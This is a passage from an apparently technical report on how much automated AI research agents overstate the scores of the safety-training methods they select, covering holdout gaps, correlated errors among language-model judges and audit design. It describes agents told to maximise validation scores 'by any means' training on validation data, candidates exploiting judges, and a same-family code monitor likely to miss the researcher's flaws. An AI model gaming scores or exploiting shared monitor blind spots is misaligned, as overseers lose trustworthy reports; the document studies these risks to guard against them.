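where N_j is the number of ways to place the first j improvements among the 50 submissions, given that the first submission always counts as one, and δ_j is the share of the allowed error probability set aside for that step. With 5,000 validation examples, this limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper inequality for right-or-wrong answers narrows the range across the five tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The observed gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points, inside the limits in all five.

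Unusually for a safeguard, one-bit feedback did not reduce these agents' performance, but it would protect less on a typical safety benchmark. With 200 questions and 150 submissions, the same formula allows an error of about 27 points at the seventh improvement. The ordinary runs all used at least 5,000 validation examples. Noise is five times as large with 200 questions as with 5,000, so the close agreement between validation and holdout scores might not carry over.

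Bertran and colleagues also tried to make agents overfit. They gave the explorers the validation examples and labels, told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and for several tasks used a smaller validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers set a new best score 102 times, and in 38 of those cases the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer in each of those 38 cases, and in 6 of the other 64.

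The 38 cases provide little evidence about selection by score, because every explorer had found a way to train on the validation examples. They do show that the check can detect overfitting, which makes the absence of overfitting in the ordinary runs more convincing. They also show that the check offers no protection if agents can read the test questions, however honest those agents are under normal conditions.

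One observation from Wen and colleagues fits this explanation. Early in their run, the agents' methods grew more complex as scores rose. Later, scores kept rising while complexity stayed almost the same, so the agents were not simply adding more tricks.

### Gaps measured in research agents

Other studies have found larger gaps. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) ran agents for 24 hours on each of 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The agents measured their own progress on validation data, and the researchers counted how often the final solution would have won a medal. With an existing agent called AIDE, validation results kept improving throughout the 24 hours, while test results levelled off and even fell slightly.

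Choosing each run's final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using the test score throughout the search would have raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the agent. Most of the loss therefore came from the final choice, not from a misdirected search. These figures measure the loss against the best candidate, not selection optimism.

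They probably overstate that loss, because a solution chosen for its test score and then judged by the same score has benefited from luck on the test. The same objection applies to a remedy that Toledo and colleagues suggest, which is to submit the top three solutions and count the best. This added about 10 points to the medal rate, but someone who must deploy one model would need another test to tell which of the three to use.

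Much the same team later revised the diagnosis in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They first reproduced the decline by letting agents grade themselves, each with its own way of splitting the data. They then fixed one split for every candidate, hid the labels and ran the scoring outside the agents' control. With self-grading, solutions would on average have reached percentile 56.8 among the human entries after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed, hidden scoring, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

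The researchers also tested whether to pick the final solution by its score on the data that guided the search or by its score on data the search had never used. The results were nearly the same. If the agents had fitted the search data closely, picking by scores on the unseen data should have given better solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the data, but they add that real overfitting may still appear with more compute.

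This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds for someone forecasting selection optimism, because choosing the luckiest data split is selection on noise, which is what the Gaussian forecast describes. Self-grading also produced some very large errors. In one case, a bug in an agent's evaluation code gave perfect validation scores on any split, which ruined the rest of the search. Fixed external scoring is clearly worth having, and the AAR pipelines in both Anthropic studies already use it.

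*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of the usual gap between validation and test improvement. It ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, with 100 experiments per run. The tasks included fairness, privacy and making a model forget chosen facts, which are closer to safety work than Kaggle contests are. On a scale where 100 points separate the worst possible result from the best, the average gap was 2.5 to 4.5 points, depending on the agent. The average test improvement was 13 to 19 points.

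The gap was larger where agents made more progress. It averaged 3 to 8 points on the nine tasks where small changes often helped, compared with 1 to 2 on the other nine. These averages ignore sign, so they count runs that did better on the test than in validation as well as runs that did worse, and the average overstatement could be smaller. But Zou and colleagues count any result below the starting model as zero improvement, which hides part of the gap in the worst runs.

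None of these studies measured optimism at many values of n, so none can establish a growth rate. Bertran and colleagues come closest to ruling one out, because an agent that used 300 exact scores as the voting trick does would gain about 8 points on 5,000 yes-or-no questions, and a gap that large would have been obvious. Their results fit growth like the square root of log n, but would also fit moderately faster growth.

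The results from Hambardzumyan and colleagues also favour slow growth in the gap. With fixed scoring, the final solution was about 4 percentile points behind the best one available after 24 hours, and slightly less than 4 after 72. Tripling the number of candidates from a few hundred should raise the Gaussian forecast by little more than a tenth, too small a change to detect when the averages have standard errors of over 3 points. Self-grading probably explains most of the widening gap that Toledo and colleagues observed, which looks like faster growth. Zou and colleagues stopped every run at 100 experiments, so their figures give a typical gap at that n but not at larger n.

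### Errors that fresh questions would repeat

These studies all define the true score as the same measure on fresh data. That is sensible for image recognition, where a model that labels new pictures correctly has done what people wanted. It also means the studies can detect luck on the test questions but not systematic error in the measure. If a judge overrates evasive answers, it will overrate them on the holdout questions too, and the validation and holdout scores will agree.

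Compression doesn't rule out shortcuts, because they can be described in a few words, such as "choose the most common answer" or "refuse anything doubtful". A reproducer could follow either instruction without seeing the test and would get the same inflated score. A successful reproduction is good evidence that a method's score doesn't come from a lucky seed or from fitting the test questions, but it isn't evidence that the score measures safety.

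Tests on quite different data can catch some of what remains. Wen and colleagues took two ideas that agents had found on the chat data and applied them to maths and coding, allowing changes to settings but not to the method. The best-scoring idea worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code. They also tried one of the top ideas with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but the method may instead suit only its original models and data, and this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

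In a forecast, the part of selection optimism that comes from noise needs only a limited correction for adaptive search. If the test has thousands of questions and agents see only scores, the Gaussian figure can be used unchanged. If agents optimized against the same few hundred questions for many generations, it is reasonable to increase the figure by about two-thirds, as in the guessing example, where the error rose from 9 points to 15. Systematic error needs a separate estimate, which should grow with the number of generations that led to the winner. Estimating its size per generation requires a second test whose errors differ from those of the first.

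## Allowing for errors that candidates and judges share

Candidates share errors because agents tend to propose variations on one idea, and this makes selection optimism smaller than the Gaussian forecast. Two tests often share errors too, especially when language models judge both, which makes the optimism harder to detect.

### Common, family and individual error

A candidate's systematic error B is the sum of three parts:

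B = C + F + I.

The common error C is the same for all candidates. The family error F is the same for all candidates trained with the same type of method, and the individual error I is specific to one candidate. Suppose a judge mistakes vague answers for honest ones. The judge overrates all candidates if the test questions draw vague answers from every model (C), a whole family if its training method makes models vaguer than other methods do (F), and a single candidate if its training data happens to contain many vague answers (I).

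The mathematics is simplest when the score errors of any two candidates have the same correlation r. Each error is then the sum of a shared part with standard deviation √r · s_E and an individual part with standard deviation √(1 − r) · s_E. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so only the individual parts help to decide the winner. If the candidates are equally good,

selection optimism = √(1 − r) · m_n · s_E,

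which is √(1 − r) times the value for independent errors. If true values differ, the optimism falls further, because small errors rarely overturn real differences. With the accurate test (s_V = 10, s_E = 5) and 150 candidates, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the forecast from 5.9 points to 3.1.

Effective n is the number of independent candidates that would give the same selection optimism. The table shows effective n for 150 equally good candidates with s_E = 5.

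| Correlation r | Selection optimism | Typical size of the shared error | Effective n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.2 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3 |

Correlation therefore reduces the average overestimate but makes the error in the winner's score harder to predict. With r = 0.9, the score is only 4.2 points too high on average, but the shared error could easily make it 1 point too low or 9 points too high. Adding candidates doesn't narrow that range, and the ranking can't be used to tell where in the range the winner's error falls.

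Real candidates come in families, so some of their errors are more correlated than others. Suppose that between families, true value has a standard deviation of 6 points and error has a standard deviation of 3. Within a family, the standard deviations are 3 for true value and 2 for error. The table compares three ways to divide 150 candidates among families, ignoring noise.

| Search | Gain in true value | Selection optimism |
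| --- | --- | --- |
| One family of 150 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Ten families of 15 | 12.8 | 4.2 |
| 150 families of one | 15.7 | 4.5 |

The narrow search has the smallest optimism but also the worst winner, so a low effective n is not worth aiming for. But this comparison depends on how the families differ. If they differed by 3 points in true value and 6 in error, the winner from 150 families would be no better than the winner from one, and the optimism would be nearly five times as large.

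The number of method families in a search also affects how likely it is to include an exploit and how easy the exploit is to spot. Suppose 5 percent of families fool the judge badly. A search within one family has a 5 percent chance of using such a family, but then every candidate is an exploit and none stands out. A search across ten families has a 40 percent chance of including at least one. The exploit will probably get the top score, but that score will be conspicuously higher than those of the other families.

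### Measured similarity between models

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often pairs of 66 well-known ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85 percent, whereas it would be 62 percent for models of the same accuracy that made mistakes independently.

Those figures correspond to an error correlation of about 0.6. If the 66 models were equally good, the best score would be too high by 63 percent of the amount forecast for independent errors, and effective n would be about 9. The researchers also ran an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10, in which earlier scores guide later choices. Twenty random designs from that search agreed on 97.5 percent of images at an accuracy of 96.8 percent, which also implies a correlation of about 0.6.

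Mania and colleagues used this similarity to tighten the guarantee for candidates fixed in advance. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the ordinary calculation allows about 257,000 models before one is likely to have a score more than a percentage point off. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. The number rises to 100 million if we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, though the real models didn't quite satisfy this assumption.

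On a safety benchmark, the same calculation requires only the item-level results. In the earlier example, equally good candidates that got half of 200 questions right disagreed on 10 percent of them. This implies a correlation of 0.8, so 150 such candidates have an effective n of about 5. These calculations cover only luck on shared questions. Estimating the correlation of systematic errors would require a second, trusted test on a sample of candidates.

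### How alike the candidates are

In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the agents could try any method, but a single method dominated the search for each of the ten faults, though it was not always the same one. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attribute this to the dominant literature. The agents' shared survey of earlier research may have reinforced it.

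Whether family error adds to selection optimism depends on how the agents settled on their family. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and switched to preference optimisation around the midpoint, once it scored better. Because the score influenced that choice, any error that raised preference optimisation's scores made the agents more likely to choose it. For sycophancy, the agents hardly tried any other family, so the family error acts like a common error and could have either sign.

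Human ideas did not keep the search broad for long. Chen and colleagues ran teams of five agents on jailbreaks and gave each agent a different idea from an experienced researcher. They measured diversity in bits, where 0 means that all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means an even spread over eight families. These teams started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents all started from one human idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all teams were near 0.4 bits, including those given no human ideas. Final scores did not differ detectably across seven runs of each type.

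Wen and colleagues had more success in the April study. Nine agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Nine agents with distinct directions stayed diverse, improved faster and reached higher scores. A long list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance did not work as well. The list leaned heavily towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced that bias but did not eliminate it.

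The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the difference. The difference could also arise because a broad direction lasts longer than a specific idea. Chen and colleagues told their agents to implement the human idea faithfully, but let them abandon it if another mechanism clearly worked better.

Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety by having a judge reject any proposal it rated as too unsurprising. The winning methods became more novel, and their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. This filter widens the search, but it also means that proposals are selected partly by the judge's standard of novelty.

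A shared label is only a rough guide to shared error. Two methods that both use preference optimisation can fool a judge in different ways, so a 98 percent share does not mean a correlation of 0.98. These figures suggest that effective n is well below the number of candidates, but they are not precise enough to show how far below.

### Reusing one judge

Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces noise but not systematic error. If 150 candidates have true values with a standard deviation of 10, and noise and systematic error each have a standard deviation of 5, the selection optimism is 10.8 points with one scoring per candidate and 7.2 with an average of four. Averaging more scorings cannot reduce it below 5.9.

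A judge's systematic error also carries over from one run to the next. If a developer adopts the best method from 100 runs that share a judge and test 150 candidates each, that error affects the choice as it would in a single search of 15,000 candidates. In the Gaussian model, the optimism is about 50 percent higher than in one run. If one candidate in a thousand is an exploit that this judge rewards heavily, the chance that an exploit wins rises from 14 percent in one run to near certainty across all 100.

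Such a search can happen without anyone planning it. Agents read published methods and build on them, so a winner from one run becomes a starting point for later ones. The same happens across model generations if developers train each new model with the methods that scored best on the last, and inherited error can then also accumulate. Switching to a newer judge resets the count only to the extent that the new judge makes different mistakes.

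### How often language models make the same mistakes

When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time, while random wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on specialised questions, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

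A model acting as judge favours models that share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers that it would not have given.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judges all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Llama model 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. The link between similarity and score remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy,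 with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, so judges favoured similar models not only because those models were more accurate. They also found that leading models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

Several studies from 2026 express this as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If k judges have equally large errors with an average correlation r, their average is as precise as that of

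k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. This is a different quantity from effective n, which concerns the highest score and not the average. With r = 0.5, 150 candidates have an effective n of 20, but a panel of 150 judges is worth only 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

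Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured newer models from three different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56 on a general test of which answer is better and 0.60 on a test of safety preferences. On either test, the three models together were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias, a well-known preference for whichever answer comes first or second, has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026. Other biases remain, and different judges tend to show them on the same texts. In a test that changed the emotional tone of texts, the choice of text accounted for 90 percent of the variation in whether judges changed their verdicts. The paper cautions that some rewrites may have changed more than the tone, and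 that only human judgements could settle whether they did.

### One model family in most of the roles

Chen and colleagues assigned most of the work in their study to models from a single developer.

| Role | Model |
| --- | --- |
| Surveying earlier research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposing and testing methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approving code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Running and judging Petri audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
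| Scanning finished work for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Confirming suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Creating training data for the early Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

The researcher and the monitor that approves its code are the same model, so if the researcher overlooks a flaw in its method, the monitor may well overlook it too. The monitor should be better at catching plain rule-breaking, such as using benchmark data, because it has an explicit list of things to look for.

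The main experiments trained open models from other developers, so a judge's preference for models from its own family was not a direct concern. Many of the benchmark scores came from fixed rules or specialised detectors, and nobody used the Petri audits to choose a method. The audits were therefore a reasonably independent check in these experiments, although the Petri judge may share errors with the language models that graded some of the benchmarks.

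In the week-long runs and the work on the early Claude Opus 4.8, the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so another audit with the same judge would repeat its bias. In the Opus work, the model in training also belonged to the Claude family. If the judge favours Claude models in general, the error is mostly common to every version, including the untrained one, so it would raise all their scores without changing which version scores highest.

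### Why a hundred studies can be worth three

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole bodies of research. Before releasing a new model, a developer has to combine many studies into one estimate of how safe the model is. They argue that this estimate can be badly overconfident even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the uncertainties are correlated. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten fail together.

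The paper names two sources of correlation besides the weights and training data that agents share. Human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods, assumptions and concepts. Automation makes the connections between studies harder to trace because agents produce far more studies than human researchers do.

Averaging many studies reduces error much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose 100 studies each estimate the same safety margin, with errors that have a standard deviation of s and a pairwise correlation of 0.3. The variance of their sum is the total of 100 variances of s² and 9,900 covariances of 0.3s², or 3,070s². Dividing by 100² gives a variance of 0.307s² for the mean, compared with 0.01s² if the studies were independent.

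The 100 studies therefore carry about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and adding more studies could not raise this above 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3. Suppose s is 20 points and the studies put the model an average of 15 points above a safety threshold. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be 2 points, and a model that was really at the threshold would have less than a one in a trillion chance of scoring this high. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 11 points and the chance is about 9 percent.

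The same correlation would reduce selection optimism, the inflation in the best candidate's score, by 16 percent when the candidates are equally good. But shared errors also make the average of many studies much less trustworthy.

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Bowkis and colleagues give no estimate of the correlation between alignment studies, and the correlations measured between judges, mostly 0.2 to 0.6, come from a different task. A single correlation may also not capture how the papers depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can be dependent even when no two papers are correlated, and that correlations can appear suddenly when a new model gains an ability that many papers had assumed it lacked.

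Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is safer because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide whether a fix works. This answers the worry about a single method on a single benchmark, but it doesn't justify concluding from hundreds of such results that a model is safe, because the benchmarks may share a flaw.

Researchers can also reduce the error by checking a shared assumption directly, provided somebody has noticed it. If one assumption causes the whole correlation in the example, verifying it lowers the standard error from 11 points to 1.7. Another hundred studies that rely on the assumption would reduce the error far less.

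Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map the dependencies between pieces of evidence. They also suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to retain as much of its information as possible. People could check these studies more easily, but they would depend on the agents to preserve what matters.

### What other judges add

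The simplest remedy is to use different judges. The table shows how much averaging over a panel reduces the typical error, compared with a single judge from that panel. It includes *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Independent judges' worth | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge asked repeatedly (systematic error only) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
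| Three frontier models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 | 84% |
| Nine models, Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 21 combinations, *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Five open models with two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Six frontier and five open models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 | 51% |

New prompts for the same model add less than new models do. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model review a judge's verdicts, and a reviewer from another family did better than one from the same family on three of four biases. But using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

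Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independence, with an error correlation of only 0.07 on the general test. But the weak models were right only about two-thirds of the time, which can offset the benefit of independence. A panel of the three leading models was more accurate than the mixed panel on the general test, by 93.3 percent to 91.5, but less accurate on the safety test, by 68.0 percent to 71.3.

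A second judge can also be more useful as a check than as part of an average. Suppose judge A chooses the winner, and A's systematic error makes the winner's score too high by O. If judge B's errors are equally large and have a correlation ρ with A's, B's score for the same winner is too high by ρO on average, and the gap between the two scores averages only (1 − ρ)O. If O is 5.9 points and ρ is 0.56, B's score is still 3.3 points too high and the gap is 2.6 points, so treating the gap as the whole error would underestimate it by more than half.

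These examples probably make judges look more independent than they are. The measured correlations come from verdicts on single answers, while a leaderboard score averages over hundreds of answers. Averaging reduces unrelated errors but not shared biases, so two judges' errors about a whole candidate may well be more correlated.

### What rules and people add

Rule-based scorers, which compare an answer with a key or count something in the text, make errors for different reasons than judges do. In the week-long runs, Chen and colleagues worried that a model that produced gibberish would get a good safety rating because a judge would find nothing to object to. They therefore used a rule that marks a response as degenerate if it has fewer than three words or if fewer than 40 percent of its words are distinct. This rule doesn't depend on any judge's taste. Varied nonsense would still pass it,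 but a candidate would have to exploit the judge and the rule at once.

Most safety properties are too subtle for a rule to score, so usually only part of the score is independent. Two benchmarks can also be less different than they seem. Chen and colleagues required each benchmark for a fault to differ from the others in at least one of subject area, data generation method, scorer, or type of interaction, so two benchmarks could meet the requirement and still use the same judge.

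Human spot checks add the most independence per judgement. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. People can also measure the common error, which no comparison among candidates reveals. If a person and the judge disagree on 10 percent of a winner's answers, the person can check 150 answers to estimate the error in the judge's average to within about 5 points. At three minutes per answer, this takes 7.5 hours and costs about $1,100 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers.

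Kohli cites a 2025 proof that a judge no more capable than the model it grades can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half, whatever statistical correction is used. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share before deciding how to combine their votes. Human labels also contain errors, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss the same subtle ones.

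Spot checks should compare the judge's average scores with human averages, since a high correlation between the two sets of scores can be misleading. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on executives' decisions, a DeepSeek judge's scores correlated strongly with human scores, but the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. On a leaderboard, that pattern inflates the winner's score most, so a team with time for only a few hundred human checks should use many of them on the winner and the rest on candidates picked at random.

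## Measuring the divergence in a finished run

Human spot checks can show how much a judge overrates the winner, but the winner's score may also be too high because of luck or because the test rewards the wrong thing. Once a run is over, a team can separate these causes by remeasuring the winner several times, changing one thing each time. This requires tests that were not used in the search, so the team has to plan for it before the agents start.

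### The order of the measurements

1. Before the search, set aside new questions for every benchmark in the score, a judge that will grade nothing during the search, and at least one test of a different kind.
2. When the search ends, freeze the winner, the untrained model and about 20 candidates picked at random.
3. Score them all on the new questions with the original judge.
4. Have the new judge grade the same answers.
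5. Run the different kind of test.
6. Audit methods from several ranks of the leaderboard.

The table shows what steps 3 to 5 might give for an invented run, in points of headroom closed.

| Measurement | Winner | Average of 20 random candidates | Winner's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboard score | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| New questions, original judge | 53 | 35 | 18 |
| Same answers, new judge | 45 | 31 | 14 |
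| Different kind of test | 25 | 21 | 4 |

The winner loses 35 points: 7 to noise, 8 to judge bias and 20 to poor validity (the original test partly measures something other than the safety property people care about). Random candidates, which weren't chosen for their scores, also lose 14 points, so a team that measured only the winner would attribute too much of the drop to selection. Selection accounts for only 21 of the 35 points: 7 from noise, 4 from judge bias and 10 from poor validity.

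In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure with agents that wrote programs to predict the properties of materials. The agents made 701 attempts, searching separately for better input features, models, representations and training data. The researchers froze the best program from each search, then scored these programs and the starting program once on data that no agent had seen. For nine of ten properties, the program with the best search score also did best on the new data, and 89.3 percent of the pairwise rankings held. The exception was a property with only 128 test cases. Scoring every frozen program also revealed a change that had improved the search score by 1.4 percent but made predictions on new data 3.0 percent worse.

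The safest holdout is one that doesn't exist during the search. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had agents look for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of euro-area growth, in three runs totaling 661 experiments. He added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had ended. On the search data, the three winners' errors were 14, 49 and 19 percent smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts. On the later data, two winners still beat the average, but the one that had been 19 percent better was 9 percent worse. Shin calls such a holdout a "guardrail rather than proof", because a language model may already contain information about the period. The same worry applies to any public safety benchmark that was in an agent's training data.

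### What each drop means

The drop in score on new questions measures how much luck raised the score on the old ones, and it can be very large when the test is small. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. They also restarted GEPA, a program that optimises prompts, from its best result on two tasks. With 16 validation questions, its score rose by 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

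Holding back a small set of questions from the loop removes most of this error. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used, which took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. This eliminated the bias in the reported gain on average and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

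A team that held out no questions can still recover part of this measurement from its logs. The method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly splits the questions used in the search into two parts, picks the best candidate on one part and scores it on the other. This corrects for the bias from choosing among finished candidates. It can't remove the effect of what the agents learned during the search, because their feedback depended on all the questions.

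Re-scoring with the same judge should come before changing the judge, since judges are noisy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) called the same judge repeatedly and found that 44.7 percent of the variance in its scores was noise. Someone who compares single verdicts from two judges on a few answers could easily mistake that noise for bias.

A new judge reveals errors that repetition misses. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as when one judge regraded the same answer. Some of this variation came from differences in strictness, with one judge averaging 0.898 for faithfulness to a source and another 0.823. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates strictness from judges' disagreements about particular answers in a safety benchmark called AILuminate.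 The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in ratings, and those disagreements accounted for another 16.7 percent.

The second judge's strictness lowers the random candidates' scores about as much as the winner's, so it mostly cancels out of the winner's lead. The comparison still underestimates the original judge's bias towards the winner, because the two judges share some errors. The shared error will show up in the different kind of test, and look like poor validity, if that test relies on rules or people, but it won't show up if the test relies on a similar judge.

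A held-out test of a different kind must still measure the same fault. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks, but in a new domain, format or set of scenarios. Lying under pressure and lying because the instructions say to are different problems, and a fix for one may not help with the other. If the scored benchmark tested one and the held-out benchmark tested the other, a drop in score would show the limits of the method, even if the original score contained no error.

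### How many audits a one-point difference takes

In the deception audits by Chen and colleagues, 100 Petri conversations gave the middle method a score of 5.42 ± 0.64 and the winner 5.65 ± 0.61, with 95 percent intervals. The half-width of such an interval is 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of audits, so single audits have a standard deviation σ of about 3.2 points. To detect a true difference δ between two methods, each method needs

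N = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

audits. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a 90 percent chance, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| Difference on the ten-point scale | Audits per method, 80% chance | Audits per method, 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 40 | 54 |
| 1 point | 161 | 215 |
| 0.5 points | 643 | 861 |
| 0.25 points | 2,570 | 3,440 |

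At 10 cents per audit, detecting a one-point difference between two methods costs about $32, which is little compared with the cost of a search. With 100 audits of each method, the chance of detecting it is only 60 percent. Using the same scenarios for both methods would reduce the number needed to about 80 each, if their ratings on a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. But in these audits, Petri generated a new scenario for each conversation.

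More audits don't reduce the judge's errors, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out for benchmarks in general. If two methods are equally safe and the judge overrates one by a point, 161 audits of each will probably produce a statistically significant difference that isn't real.

### Audits from the bottom to the top of the leaderboard

The winners in the August 2026 study were real improvements. On the held-out benchmark, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten faults, which would happen about one time in a thousand if training had done nothing. But this result doesn't measure selection optimism, because a method can beat the untrained model and still have a score that is far too high.

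The audits by rank come closer to measuring the divergence. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods that had passed the capability checks and had positive scores, then audited one near the bottom, one at the 10th percentile, one near the middle and the winner. The Gaussian model, which assumes that leaderboard scores follow a bell curve, predicts a constant slope. The table compares the audits with that prediction, drawn as a straight line through the bottom and middle methods. Lower values are safer.

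| Fault | Bottom | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception, audited | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Deception, straight line | 8.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Prompt injection, audited | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Prompt injection, straight line | 7.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 | −2.8 |

The line fits the lower half of both leaderboards well but fails in the upper half. For deception, the winner's interval is far from the predicted 2.9. For prompt injection, the line predicts a score above 1, the maximum on that scale. Both predictions assume a bell curve. If many methods had scores close to the winner's, the line would predict a much smaller gain at the top.

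Chen and colleagues suggest, as one of three explanations, that the benchmarks may have a ceiling beyond which a higher score no longer corresponds to anything the audit measures. In that case, much of the winner's lead over the middle method is selection optimism.

Alternatively, there may be a limit to how safe models this small can become with half an hour of training. This is plausible for prompt injection, where the winner is already near the bottom of the scale. It is harder to judge for deception, where the scale leaves a lot of room for improvement but the winner may not be capable of it.

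Finally, safety may improve with the logarithm of the score, so that each doubling of the score brings the same gain. The deception winner closed 82 percent of the headroom. Suppose the bottom method closed 1 percent and the middle one 40. Going from the bottom to the middle then takes 5.3 doublings and improves the audit by 2.7 points, or about half a point per doubling. Going from the middle to the top takes one more doubling. The audits can't rule out a half-point gain from that doubling, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from the winner being 0.7 points safer to 1.1 points less safe.

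Four methods per fault, on two faults, are too few to choose among these explanations. Each rank has only one method, which might be unusually safe or unsafe for its rank, and auditing it more often wouldn't show whether it is. If methods of similar rank differ in safety by a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a one-point difference between the top and middle groups would take about 18 methods per group with 100 audits each, or 24 with 20 audits each. The second design needs 480 audits per group instead of 1,800.

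Low-ranked methods are also worth auditing. The lowest-ranked deception method was less safe than the untrained model, which scored 7.5, so a slightly positive leaderboard score isn't evidence of improvement.

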